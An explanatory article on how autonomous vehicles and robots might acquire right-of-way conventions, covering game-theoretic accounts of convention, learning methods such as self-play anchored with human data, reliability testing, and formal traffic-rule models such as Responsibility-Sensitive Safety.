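# Can robots learn right-of-way and other social conventions instead of having them programmed?

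## Right-of-way as a convention, and the ways a robot can acquire one

Right-of-way, or priority, is the right to go first where two paths cross. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians settle it many times a day, partly by traffic law and partly by unwritten habits. Self-driving cars and delivery robots on crowded pavements have to settle it with the same people. Engineers can hand-code the rules one at a time, or they can have the robot learn how to behave from recordings of people, from interaction or from people's stated preferences. Most of the evidence on how well learning works comes from cars.

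In a 2009 test, one of Google's self-driving cars could not get through a four-way stop, an intersection with a stop sign on every approach. It waited for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward. A 2015 New York Times article, *Google’s Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, reported the test. Slashdot's *How Autonomous Cars' Safety Features Clash With Normal Driving* quoted the article, and ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* summarised it for lawyers. Burkhard Bilger had described much the same behaviour in the New Yorker in 2013, and the blog post *Burkhard Bilder's brilliant New Yorker essay on driverless cars* (2013) reproduces the passage. Most drivers nose into the intersection while the previous car is still passing through, but the Google car waited until the crossing was clear and lost its turn. Sebastian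 Thrun, who had founded the project, told Bilger that "the nudging is a kind of communication."

Google's remedy was to let the car inch forward as well and look for signs of an opening. Groden (2015), in *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you*, explained that creeping forward at a stop sign also shows other drivers which way a car is about to go. She added that human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars drove too cautiously. This is weak evidence that the cars were too cautious, since people also rear-end one another, and 16 accidents with no comparison group can't show whether the cars' caution or ordinary inattention by the drivers behind them was responsible. The four-way stop is better evidence, because the car followed the written rule there and got stuck when the drivers around it were following a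 different one.

### A game with two cars

Right-of-way is a convention, and philosophers and economists have a fairly exact account of what a convention is. The account rests on coordination games. In these games, people do well only if their choices fit together, and there is more than one way to fit them together. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The economist H. Peyton Young defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects, in an interaction that has more than one equilibrium.

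Young's formula shortens a definition from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full. For Lewis, a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Each person must also want everyone to conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that people would have wanted everyone to follow on the same condition. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right meets the definition because driving on the left would have worked as well.

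Right-of-way needs a slightly different game, because one driver has to do the opposite of the other. Suppose two cars approach a crossroads and each can go or wait. Car A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 2 |
| **Car A waits** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The figures are illustrative, but their order is the one Sugden (2005) gives in *Coordination* for two drivers who can each slow down or maintain speed. A driver loses little by slowing down while the other passes. If both slow down, they still have to settle who goes first, which is worse for both, and if neither slows down, they crash.

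The two outcomes in which one car goes and the other waits are stable, because neither car gains by switching alone. If B waits, A gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting. If A goes, B gets 2 by waiting and −10 by going. The same reasoning holds with the cars swapped, and the payoffs don't favour either outcome over the other.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random whether to go or wait. Let B go with probability *p*. Going then gives A an average payoff of 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 3 − 13*p*, while waiting gives 2*p*. These are equal when *p* = 0.2, and by symmetry A must also go with probability 0.2. Both cars wait 64% of the time, they crash 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and each driver's expected payoff is only 0.4. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if B became even slightly more likely to go, A would do best to wait every time.

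Drivers do much better with a shared cue, such as who arrived first, if the first to arrive goes and the other waits. The driver whose turn it is gets 3 and would get 0 by hesitating, while the other gets 2 and would get −10 by pushing in. Neither has a reason to depart from the pattern, and a driver who is first half the time averages 2.5, with no crashes. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann, because the cue ties the drivers' choices together. A traffic light is another such cue. *Convention as correlated equilibrium* (Vanderschraaf, 1995) proposed defining convention itself in these terms, with the further condition that each person wants their intended action to be common knowledge. That condition fits the four-way stop rather well, because a driver who means to go gains if the others know it and can easily show them by nudging forward.

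The game also explains the Google car's trouble. A person who meets a car that always waits does best by going every time, which earns 3 instead of the average of 2.5 from taking turns. The waiting car gets 2. This outcome is an equilibrium, but it favors the person. The car loses little in a single encounter, but at a busy intersection each new driver faces the same choice, so the car never gets to go.

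A robot has to find the convention that its neighbours already use, because even a sound convention can fail when others follow a different one. Suppose the robot gives way to whichever car is on its right, the human driver goes by order of arrival, and the two cues are unrelated. In half of their encounters the cues agree, and the pair averages 2.5. In a quarter both go, and in a quarter both wait. The overall average is −1.25 each, which is worse than rolling dice. Real drivers would brake on seeing the other car move, so this figure exaggerates the danger. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, call two conventions incompatible when a mixture like this is no longer an equilibrium.

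Two objections to Lewis's definition matter for robots. One is to his requirement that people want others to conform. Sugden and several philosophers hold that some conventions govern real conflicts, in which the person who gives way would much rather the other gave way too. The game above meets the requirement only because the payoff for both waiting is 0. If that payoff were 2.5, order of arrival would still be stable, but the driver who yields would want the other to yield as well. People in that position have a motive to test whether a newcomer will give up its turn.

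The other objection is that some conventions are more arbitrary than others, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor. The side of the road on which people drive is about as arbitrary as a convention can be, and a robot could not work it out from physics. Under a less arbitrary rule in the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, when two vehicles meet on a steep road too narrow for passing, the one facing downhill backs up because it has more control when reversing. A robot with a good model of braking and traction might work out that rule for itself.

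### Law, and what drivers do besides

Some right-of-way conventions are law. The California handbook gives priority at an intersection to whoever arrives first, breaks ties in favour of the road user on the right, and applies the same order at four-way stops once everyone has stopped. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), requires the driver on the left to yield when two vehicles enter an all-way stop together. Legislators could have given priority to the driver on the left instead. Making the convention law publicises it, since every licensed driver is supposed to have read the rule, and adds a penalty for ignoring it.

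The law has gaps, and informal conventions fill them. If four cars reach a four-way stop together, each has another on its right, so the rule of yielding to the right doesn't settle who goes first. In Britain, the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* warns of unmarked junctions on side roads and country lanes "where nobody has priority". Drivers often work out a priority anyway. According to Smart Driving's *Unmarked crossroads*, a page for driving instructors, the volume of traffic, the width of the road and the actions of other drivers often show at a glance which is the through road. The page recommends teaching pupils never to assume priority, because what is obvious to one driver may not be obvious to the next. Drivers reduce this uncertainty with small signals. John Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin, told the Times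 that drivers use eye contact to reach agreements on the fly, and wondered where the eyes are in an autonomous vehicle.

Other informal conventions break the law. The standard example is the "Pittsburgh left", which the Los Angeles Times article *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021) describes as technically illegal but widespread. The first driver in line at a red light signals left and turns the moment the light changes, before the oncoming traffic sets off. Bryan Salesky, the chief executive of the self-driving company Argo AI, argued that a robot car must be aware of such habits to fit in with other traffic, and that cars without reasonably natural driving skills would make people angry. A car could meet that requirement by making the illegal turn itself, or by obeying the law but allowing for the turn by others, pausing at the green light while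 the oncoming driver cuts across. A car unaware of the habit would move off on green into the path of the turning driver.

It is not always clear whether a convention fills a gap in the rules or breaks one. British drivers flash their headlights to mean "you go first". The Highway Code tells them to flash only to let others know they are there, and never to take a flash as an invitation, though it cites no statute for either instruction. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* shows the reason for these instructions with a scenario in which an oncoming driver flashes, a car pulls out of a side road, and a third driver, Emily, has to brake hard. The flash might have been an invitation to either the side-road driver or Emily.

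It is also hard to say what the convention is when law and habit differ. California drivers must make a full stop at a stop sign, and the 2009 car kept waiting for other drivers to make one, which they never did. On Lewis's account, the convention is whatever nearly everyone does and expects, so if drivers habitually roll through, rolling is the convention. Margaret Gilbert objects that this leaves out what people think they ought to do. Her example is a social circle in which thank-you notes remain the convention although hardly anyone still sends them. Lewis's partial answer was that conventions tend to become norms, because people resent those who upset their expectations. Salesky's angry motorists partly support him. The dispute matters for training a robot because recordings of traffic will contain rolling stops, while a questionnaire about how cars should behave may well favour full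 ones.

### Five routes to a convention

A robot's policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does. At a four-way stop, the policy receives the positions and speeds of the other cars and sends a command to the brake or the accelerator. A robot that has acquired a convention has a policy that conforms to it. Robots can arrive at such a policy in several ways, which draw on different information.

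Engineers can hand-code informal conventions as well as legal ones, drawing on what they know about the law and local habits. Google's inching forward seems to have been hand-coded, at least as the press described the change, since the company altered the program after people had noticed the problem. Engineers can read a written rule, test it and sometimes prove things about it before the car moves. But somebody has to notice each convention and then state it exactly, including how far to nudge, how fast, how long to wait for a response, and whether any of this changes in the next city.

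Imitation learning starts from recordings that pair each situation with the action a person took in it. Training adjusts the policy until it reproduces those actions. The method's main appeal is that nobody needs to know that a convention exists, let alone describe it. But the policy learns illegal habits along with legal ones, and the recordings offer little guidance for situations that rarely appear in them. The recordings also don't include people's reasons for their actions.

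Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same kind of recordings to infer why people behaved as they did. It looks for a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes, that would make the recorded behaviour a sensible choice. For example, if a driver creeps forward at a stop sign but brakes as soon as the other car moves, this suggests that she puts some value on saving time and much more on keeping clear of other cars. The robot can then use the inferred scores to plan, even in places where no one recorded anything, and it may arrive at manoeuvres that people seldom use, such as backing up slightly to let another driver go first. The method's weakness is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and they may lead to different actions in a new situation.

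In preference learning, a person compares two ways a car might handle the same merge and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function or a policy to many such choices. These choices provide information that recordings of human driving lack, because people may want a robot to drive differently from how they drive themselves. But the method depends on how well people can tell from clips what it would be like to meet the car on the road.

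Self-play requires no human data. Copies of a policy meet repeatedly in a simulator, and trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on a reward function that engineers have written. That function might penalise collisions and delay but not include any rule about priority. In the two-car game, copies that train together and can see who arrived first might well settle on letting the first car go, but they might equally settle on letting the last one go, which earns the same score. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of cars that train in a virtual world, which may learn never to hit each other and still drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they are about to enter.

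## What theory says about learning a convention already in use

Self-play can settle on a convention that works well in the simulator but clashes with the one people follow outside it. Lerer and Peysakhovich formalized this problem. In their setup, a newcomer can practise in a simulator without limit before joining a group that already follows some equilibrium. It has only a small set of records from the group, each pairing a situation with the action a member took in it. Its goal is a best response to the group, which is the policy that earns it the most given what the others do.

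The records cover too few situations to identify the group's convention on their own. Many policies agree with the records, but far fewer belong to an equilibrium, so assuming that the group plays an equilibrium narrows the choice considerably. In a small game, a computer could list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the records most likely. Anything like real traffic has far too many equilibria to list, so Lerer and Peysakhovich used the records to guide self-play instead.

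### Steering self-play with a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem concerns a learning process called best-response dynamics. One player starts with an arbitrary policy, the other adopts the best response to it, the first adopts the best response to that, and so on until neither policy changes. The equilibrium the players reach depends on the starting policy, and the starting policies that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. Lerer and Peysakhovich changed only the starting policy, making it match what a member of the group did wherever the records show it.

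In the two-car game, each driver can go or wait. If drivers can see who arrived first, a policy consists of one action for arriving first and one for arriving second, so there are four possible starting policies. Only "go if first, wait if second" leads to first come, first served. Its opposite leads to the last car going first, and the other two lead to one car always going and the other always waiting. If a newcomer has one record of a driver who arrived second and waited, and copies that action into its starting policy, two of the four starts lead to first come, first served. If it also has a record of a driver who arrived first and went, and copies that action too, all four do.

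The theorem extends this to two-player games that meet two conditions. Best-response dynamics must always converge, and the game must have a property that Lerer and Peysakhovich call Markov strategic complements, which means that if one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response moves closer too, or at least no further away. In these games, observations from an equilibrium never shrink its basin of attraction, and at least one observation enlarges it. The proof first shows that if one start leads to the convention, any closer start does too, because the property keeps it at least as close in every round. It then finds a start outside the basin that a single observation moves inside.

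The records change only where training starts. This matters because forcing the policy to agree with them throughout training can create equilibria that the real game does not have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. If one agent must always play A, the other four can settle on B. This is not an equilibrium of the real game, because the agent playing A would switch to B if it were free to.

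A neural network has no table of actions to overwrite, so for their experiments Lerer and Peysakhovich gave each agent a combined objective to maximise:

*R* + *λ* Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *R* is the average reward that the policy *π* earns in self-play, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The sum over the recorded pairs is the log-likelihood of the group's observed actions. The weight *λ* sets how much the records count. At zero the agent learns only through self-play, and at very high values it almost only imitates. A constant weight could in principle create false equilibria, as in the game with five agents, and gradually reducing it to zero would remove the risk. In practice, a constant weight of 1 caused no visible problems. Researchers have since used human data to anchor self-play in far larger driving simulations.

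In the traffic game, ten cars move around a grid, each seeing only its immediate surroundings and where its goal lies. A car earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 for hitting a wall and 5 for hitting another car. The researchers had to phase in the collision penalty because otherwise the cars could get stuck in a policy of never moving. In 20 separate training runs, some populations learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A car earned much less when placed in a population that drove on the other side. Newcomers trained with the combined objective then joined nine cars that had already settled on a side. Twenty observations, two from each of ten cars, were enough to guide the newcomers to the group's side. Newcomers trained only to imitate the same 20 observations, without self-play, drove poorly.

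Twenty observations were enough because they only had to decide between two conventions, and the newcomers learned everything else by practicing in the simulator. In a second experiment, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 meaningless symbols. That allows 6,840 incompatible codes (20 × 19 × 18). Self-play again succeeded once a fairly small set of observations was added, while listeners trained by imitation alone failed badly. Right-of-way is probably closer to this second case. Ten yes-or-no questions about local habits, such as whether drivers roll through stop signs, would give 1,024 combinations, and each observed encounter provides evidence about only some of those habits.

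A third experiment used a game in which two agents could earn 5 points each by reaching a stag together or 1 point by stepping on a plant alone. Agents trained by self-play never learned to hunt together, because chasing the stag earns nothing while the partner is still learning. Agents trained with the combined objective often did learn it when given a moderate number of observations of agents who hunted. Some traffic habits have the same structure, since pulling out when another driver flashes their headlights helps only if that driver is actually yielding.

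All these results assume that the group already follows a stable equilibrium. This was true in the traffic game because the other nine cars were programs that had finished training together. Drivers at a real junction may follow two conventions at once, or be halfway through changing from one to another. They may also treat a robot differently from how they treat each other, as people did with the car that kept waiting. And if careful drivers brake for anyone who pushes in, others gain by pushing in, so first come, first served isn't an equilibrium. Self-play would then lead the newcomer away from the custom it observed. Lerer and Peysakhovich left conflicts of interest like this for later work.

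### Partners the robot has never met

Other researchers used no records and asked how an agent could cooperate with strangers at first meeting, a problem known as zero-shot coordination. Agents trained by plain self-play do badly at it. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces, as a baseline, scores from one kitchen layout in the cooking game Overcooked V2. These agents scored 172 with the partner they had trained with and 36 with partners from other runs of the same method.

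One remedy uses symmetry. If swapping left and right leaves a game unchanged, a policy that relies on having chosen left may fail with a stranger who chose right. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a method that looks for policies that don't depend on such choices, and its agents did better with independently trained partners in the card game Hanabi. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) later formalized the problem. But people on a road have already made the arbitrary choice, and *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents built to avoid special conventions fail with partners who use them.

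*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) proves that, in repeated two-player games, a newcomer such as a robot can fail to cooperate with a population even if its members all adapt to protect their own interests and cooperate well with each other. The members may begin each interaction with an arbitrary handshake, a sequence of moves that they use to identify what kind of partner they have. With *N* actions and *k* rounds, there are *N*²ᵏ possible handshakes. If all are equally likely, a newcomer that has seen *M* of them fails with probability (1 − 1/*N*ᵏ)(1 − *M*/*N*²ᵏ). For two actions and three rounds, there are 64 possible handshakes, and a newcomer that has seen half of them still fails 44% of the time.

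A more hopeful result from the same work is that the newcomer needs to imitate the population only until the two players have settled into a good pattern. It can then commit to a strategy that gives its partner a reason to continue that pattern. The data required still grow exponentially, but with the length of the imitated opening rather than the whole interaction. The result is a useful analogy for a road junction, although a junction is not a repeated game of this kind. A robot car has to learn from observation how drivers slow, creep and glance to settle who goes first. Once one car is plainly crossing, the other driver's wish to avoid a collision is enough to make them wait.

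A robot can also be given a description of a convention in words. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies as computer programs, test them against copies and revise them for up to two hours. In Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints, they paired these programs with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Programs by the model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the bot when the model had no description of the conventions and 20.25 when it had one. The bot scores 21.05 with itself. The researchers then trained a neural network by self-play with an added reward for matching the program's actions. This is Lerer and Peysakhovich's combined objective, with a program in place of the records. The best network trained this way scored 21.97 with the bot.

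This suggests that engineers have little reason to make a car work out the written right-of-way rules from observations. The car still needs some way to acquire the habits that no one has written down. According to the paper, scores in simulated games are not evidence of safe coordination with people.

### Three reasons for giving way

A robot that has picked the right convention may still be wrong about why people follow it. Suppose a driver reaches a junction at the same moment as a car on her right and lets it go first. She may have yielded out of courtesy, because the law told her to, or because she feared a crash. Yielding delays her by 3 seconds. If she goes instead, the other driver loses 3 seconds, she breaks the rule, and there is a 1% chance of a collision. A courteous driver who counts other people's time double would treat going as a loss of 6 seconds. A law-abiding driver might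 count breaking the rule as 10 seconds lost, and a fearful one might count a crash as 1,000, which at a 1% chance also averages 10. All three figures exceed the 3 seconds lost by yielding, so all three drivers yield, and a robot could not tell their motives apart even from a million recordings of encounters like this one.

The three drivers behave differently when the other driver stops and makes a gesture that looks like a wave. The courteous driver goes at once, since waiting now delays both of them. The law-abiding driver stays put because the car on the right still has priority, and moves only if the stand-off looks likely to last more than 10 seconds. The fearful driver creeps forward with a foot on the brake, in case the wave was meant for somebody else. A robot that inferred courtesy as the motive would trust an ambiguous gesture too readily, and one that inferred obedience to the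 law would hold up the junction. Inferring fear works well here but is dangerous elsewhere, because a robot that yields only to avoid a crash has no reason to yield to anyone it is sure will brake.

This is the identification problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers have known about since Ng and Russell introduced the method. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme example of a reward function that scores every action equally, which makes any behaviour optimal. More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that infinitely many reward functions fit a person's behaviour in a single task, but that two of them agree in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Watching a person do different tasks can therefore, in principle, identify the motive. For one class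 of problems, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which watching two agents who discount the future differently identifies the reward up to a constant. A patient and an impatient driver at the same junction might provide such a comparison, but only if they share the same values apart from their patience, which is a lot to assume.

The difficulty remains in imitation learning, even though it leaves motives out. The policy has to do something when the other driver waves, and if the recordings contain no such case, its action depends on how the network happens to generalise.

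Agreement in common situations can hide disagreement in rare ones. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much more often Hanabi players' moves succeed than the hints' literal content would predict, and took the excess as a sign of convention. People and trained agents had similar profiles in frequent situations. They differed mainly after hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. After such colour hints, people's success rate exceeded the literal prediction by 61 percentage points, compared with 14 for the most advanced agents. Such plays made up under 3% of the human total, so they would barely affect an average over all plays.

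Other people's reactions provide evidence that recordings of smooth driving lack. A horn or an angry gesture shows that somebody disapproves of what a driver just did. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from such signals to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. For people, a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) observes that machines have less need of the motive, because engineers can often make compliance one of their goals. But *Reading the Room* (2026) notes that sanctions often carry no explicit information about which rule someone broke. A driver who hears a horn at a junction may not know whether they went too soon or too late.

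Current language models are not good at this kind of inference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed them in simulated cafés and shops where everyone is subject to a hidden, arbitrary norm and a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the model had to complete new tasks without a violation. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% when told the norm, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm. The models' beliefs became more accurate mostly after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief through 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it, and gave it up only when its own move was penalized. Most people who took the same test reported relying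 on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. Of these ways to learn, learning from one's own violations is the most dangerous on a road. However, these were language models choosing moves on a grid, and a policy trained on traffic might do better or worse.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Since the telling cases are rare, testers need many encounters to estimate how often a policy fails. If each encounter fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* encounters without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet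 seen a particular complication.

Showing that a robot misjudges priority in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters therefore takes about 300,000 encounters without a mistake. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 474,000. Twenty observations were enough to choose a side of the road in the traffic game, but after 20 encounters without a mistake, the robot's error rate could still be as high as 14%.

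Even a policy that is right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without an error (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A car that negotiates priority 100 times a day would reach 1,000 encounters in ten days. For a 95% chance of making no errors in that many encounters, a policy would need an error rate of about 1 in 20,000.

Most right-of-way errors end in a brief hesitation or a honk. Crashes are much rarer, so proving anything about them takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Right-of-way decisions would be easier to evaluate if someone could check each one, because a thousand cars each making 100 a day would make 300,000 in three days.

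Those 300,000 trials may not be independent. If the layout of the junction entirely determines whether the policy fails, and the cars passed through 300 junctions 1,000 times each, the tester has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%. Cars that run the same software also share the same mistakes, so moving the fleet to a city with a different convention could make every car wrong at once. The old record would be weak evidence about the new city in any case, because the rule of three assumes that the test conditions continue.

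Errors may also come in bursts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several causes, including sudden changes in driving conditions that lead to a series of mistakes, and a first failure that corrupts the software's internal state. A policy might err once in 1,000 encounters on average, but in runs of 100, perhaps whenever a police officer is directing traffic. A run would then begin about once in 100,000 encounters. After 3,000 encounters without an error, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. This policy's rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, yet it would pass that test about 97% of the time.

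*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), by the same two authors, concludes that assuming tests are independent can make assessments extremely optimistic. It proposes building doubt about independence into the calculation and reporting the lowest confidence that the evidence supports. In some scenarios, this method gives less confidence in a system that has never failed in testing than in one that has failed a few times, perhaps because scattered failures are evidence that failures don't come in bursts.

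Failure records also need to show the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined software that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. Such software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that logs which count failures without recording their type can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Testers of priority decisions should likewise count unnecessary waiting separately from failures to yield, since unnecessary waiting mainly causes delay while failing to yield can cause a crash.

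## What written right-of-way rules can guarantee

A mathematical proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including ones that no test car has encountered. But engineers can prove things only about rules that a computer can check, and legislators write traffic laws for people.

### From a traffic law to a formula

At German intersections without signs or traffic lights, drivers must give way to traffic from the right. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned this rule and several others into formulas. They used the regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers to restate each rule precisely. They then wrote it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For a robot car and one other car, a simplified version of the rule is:

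**G** ( *other car on the right* ∧ *paths cross* ∧ *equal priority* ∧ *no working traffic light* → *robot outside the intersection* ∨ **G** *robot does not endanger other car* )

Here **G** means "at every moment from now on", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". Whenever the four conditions hold, the robot must stay out of the intersection or avoid endangering the other car. A program decides whether two cars have equal priority by comparing numbers assigned to the signs they face, such as 5 for going straight on a priority road, 3 for an approach with no sign, 2 for a give-way sign and 1 for a stop sign.

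The hardest word to define is "endanger". In the tests, a robot in the area where the two paths cross endangered the other car if that car entered the area within 1 second, or if it was within 15 metres behind the robot and braking at 1 m/s² or more. The robot also could not enter the area within half a second of the other car being there. The researchers chose these numbers, and a court might choose different ones.

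Once a rule has this form, a program can check any recorded drive against it. In recordings from two German intersections with signs, almost all drivers obeyed the priority rule. About 90% satisfied the stop-sign rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the rate was lower among drivers who did. The formula requires three seconds at a standstill just before the line, and many drivers rolled through slowly or stopped a little too late. Google's car got stuck in 2009 because of these same habits. A robot that satisfies the formula will therefore behave differently from many of the drivers around it.

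The formulas also leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, police signals and blocked views. Other researchers have filled some of these gaps. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), for example, expresses in one line the British rule that drivers give way to people who have already started to cross.

Translating a whole traffic code by hand is slow, and recent work tries to automate it. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translated Virginia's traffic law and captured the necessary timing in 83.9% of the sections evaluated. One of its formulas requires a driver to "eventually" pull over and stop for an emergency vehicle unless an officer directs otherwise, so a driver who delayed before pulling over would still comply. The formula is in linear temporal logic, which can't express durations, unlike the logic Maierhofer and colleagues used.

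### A safe distance and a proof

A formula can be used to judge recorded drives, but to stay within the rule on the road, a car needs a condition it can check as it drives and a response that will keep it safe if the condition fails. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed both in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalizes five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right-of-way as given and not taken, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

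The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The robot is travelling at speed *v* and the car ahead at speed *w*. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, while the robot accelerates at *a* throughout its response time *ρ* and only then brakes, at *b*. The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before braking, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping.

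Suppose the robot is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped car. It takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s². It can cover 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reach 16 m/s before it starts braking. Stopping from that speed takes another 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 metres, so the safe distance is 39.75 metres. If the car ahead is also moving at 15 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it will travel at least 14 metres before it stops, so the safe distance falls to about 26 metres.

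The proof that the robot never hits the car ahead is by induction. The robot sets off only when its distance from that car is safe, and it cannot hit the car while the distance remains safe. At the moment the distance becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the robot to avoid a collision by responding and braking as the formula assumes. The robot keeps braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and if it has stopped, it waits for a safe distance before moving. It is then back in the situation in which it began, so the same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe.

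When several cars are nearby, the robot works out the limit each one places on its acceleration and obeys the strictest. This is possible because RSS doesn't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it did, a car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the safety of RSS along a single lane with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. But a proof covers only the cases it assumes, and the original proof assumes that the car ahead can brake harder than the robot will. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens when it can't. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and the robot can brake at 8 m/s² but the car ahead at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the robot would stop in less space. But if the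 robot speeds up during its response time while the other car is already slowing, it gains 1.875 metres before their speeds match, and the cars collide if the gap is smaller than that. Koopman and his co-authors, one of whom worked for Mobileye's owner Intel, extended the formula to cover such cases.

### Given, not taken

Under RSS, a car with priority at a crossing can drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering its path. The car without priority has to brake in time to stay out. But even with a green light, a car must not drive into one stuck in the intersection. With the figures above, a robot approaching at 15 m/s must stop for a stuck car 45 metres away. If someone without priority enters its path only 30 metres ahead, the robot must still respond properly, and swerve if it safely can, but under RSS it isn't responsible if it can't avoid the crash. The same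 applies to a pedestrian who steps out against a red light.

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash only if they failed to respond properly, so the claim that a compliant car never causes a crash is partly true by definition. The proofs also show that a compliant car will not hit the car ahead, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. If everyone complies, nobody will collide. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, considers it unrealistic to expect no accidents, because other drivers may break the rules. He also notes that the argument about responsibility is informal, since the five rules have no exact mathematical definition.

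A court may not assign blame as RSS does. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that RSS is not based on any national law. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car departs from its prescribed response and helps someone by doing so. For example, a driver who brakes harder than the assumed maximum to avoid hitting a child has broken the rules of RSS and could be held responsible if the car behind runs into her.

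### When rules conflict

A car may have to break one rule to keep another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such conflicts. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each of which scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks that rule. If the ranking is complete, the car compares its options on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. For example, if the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, a car that can't stop before an obstacle will cross the line to avoid it.

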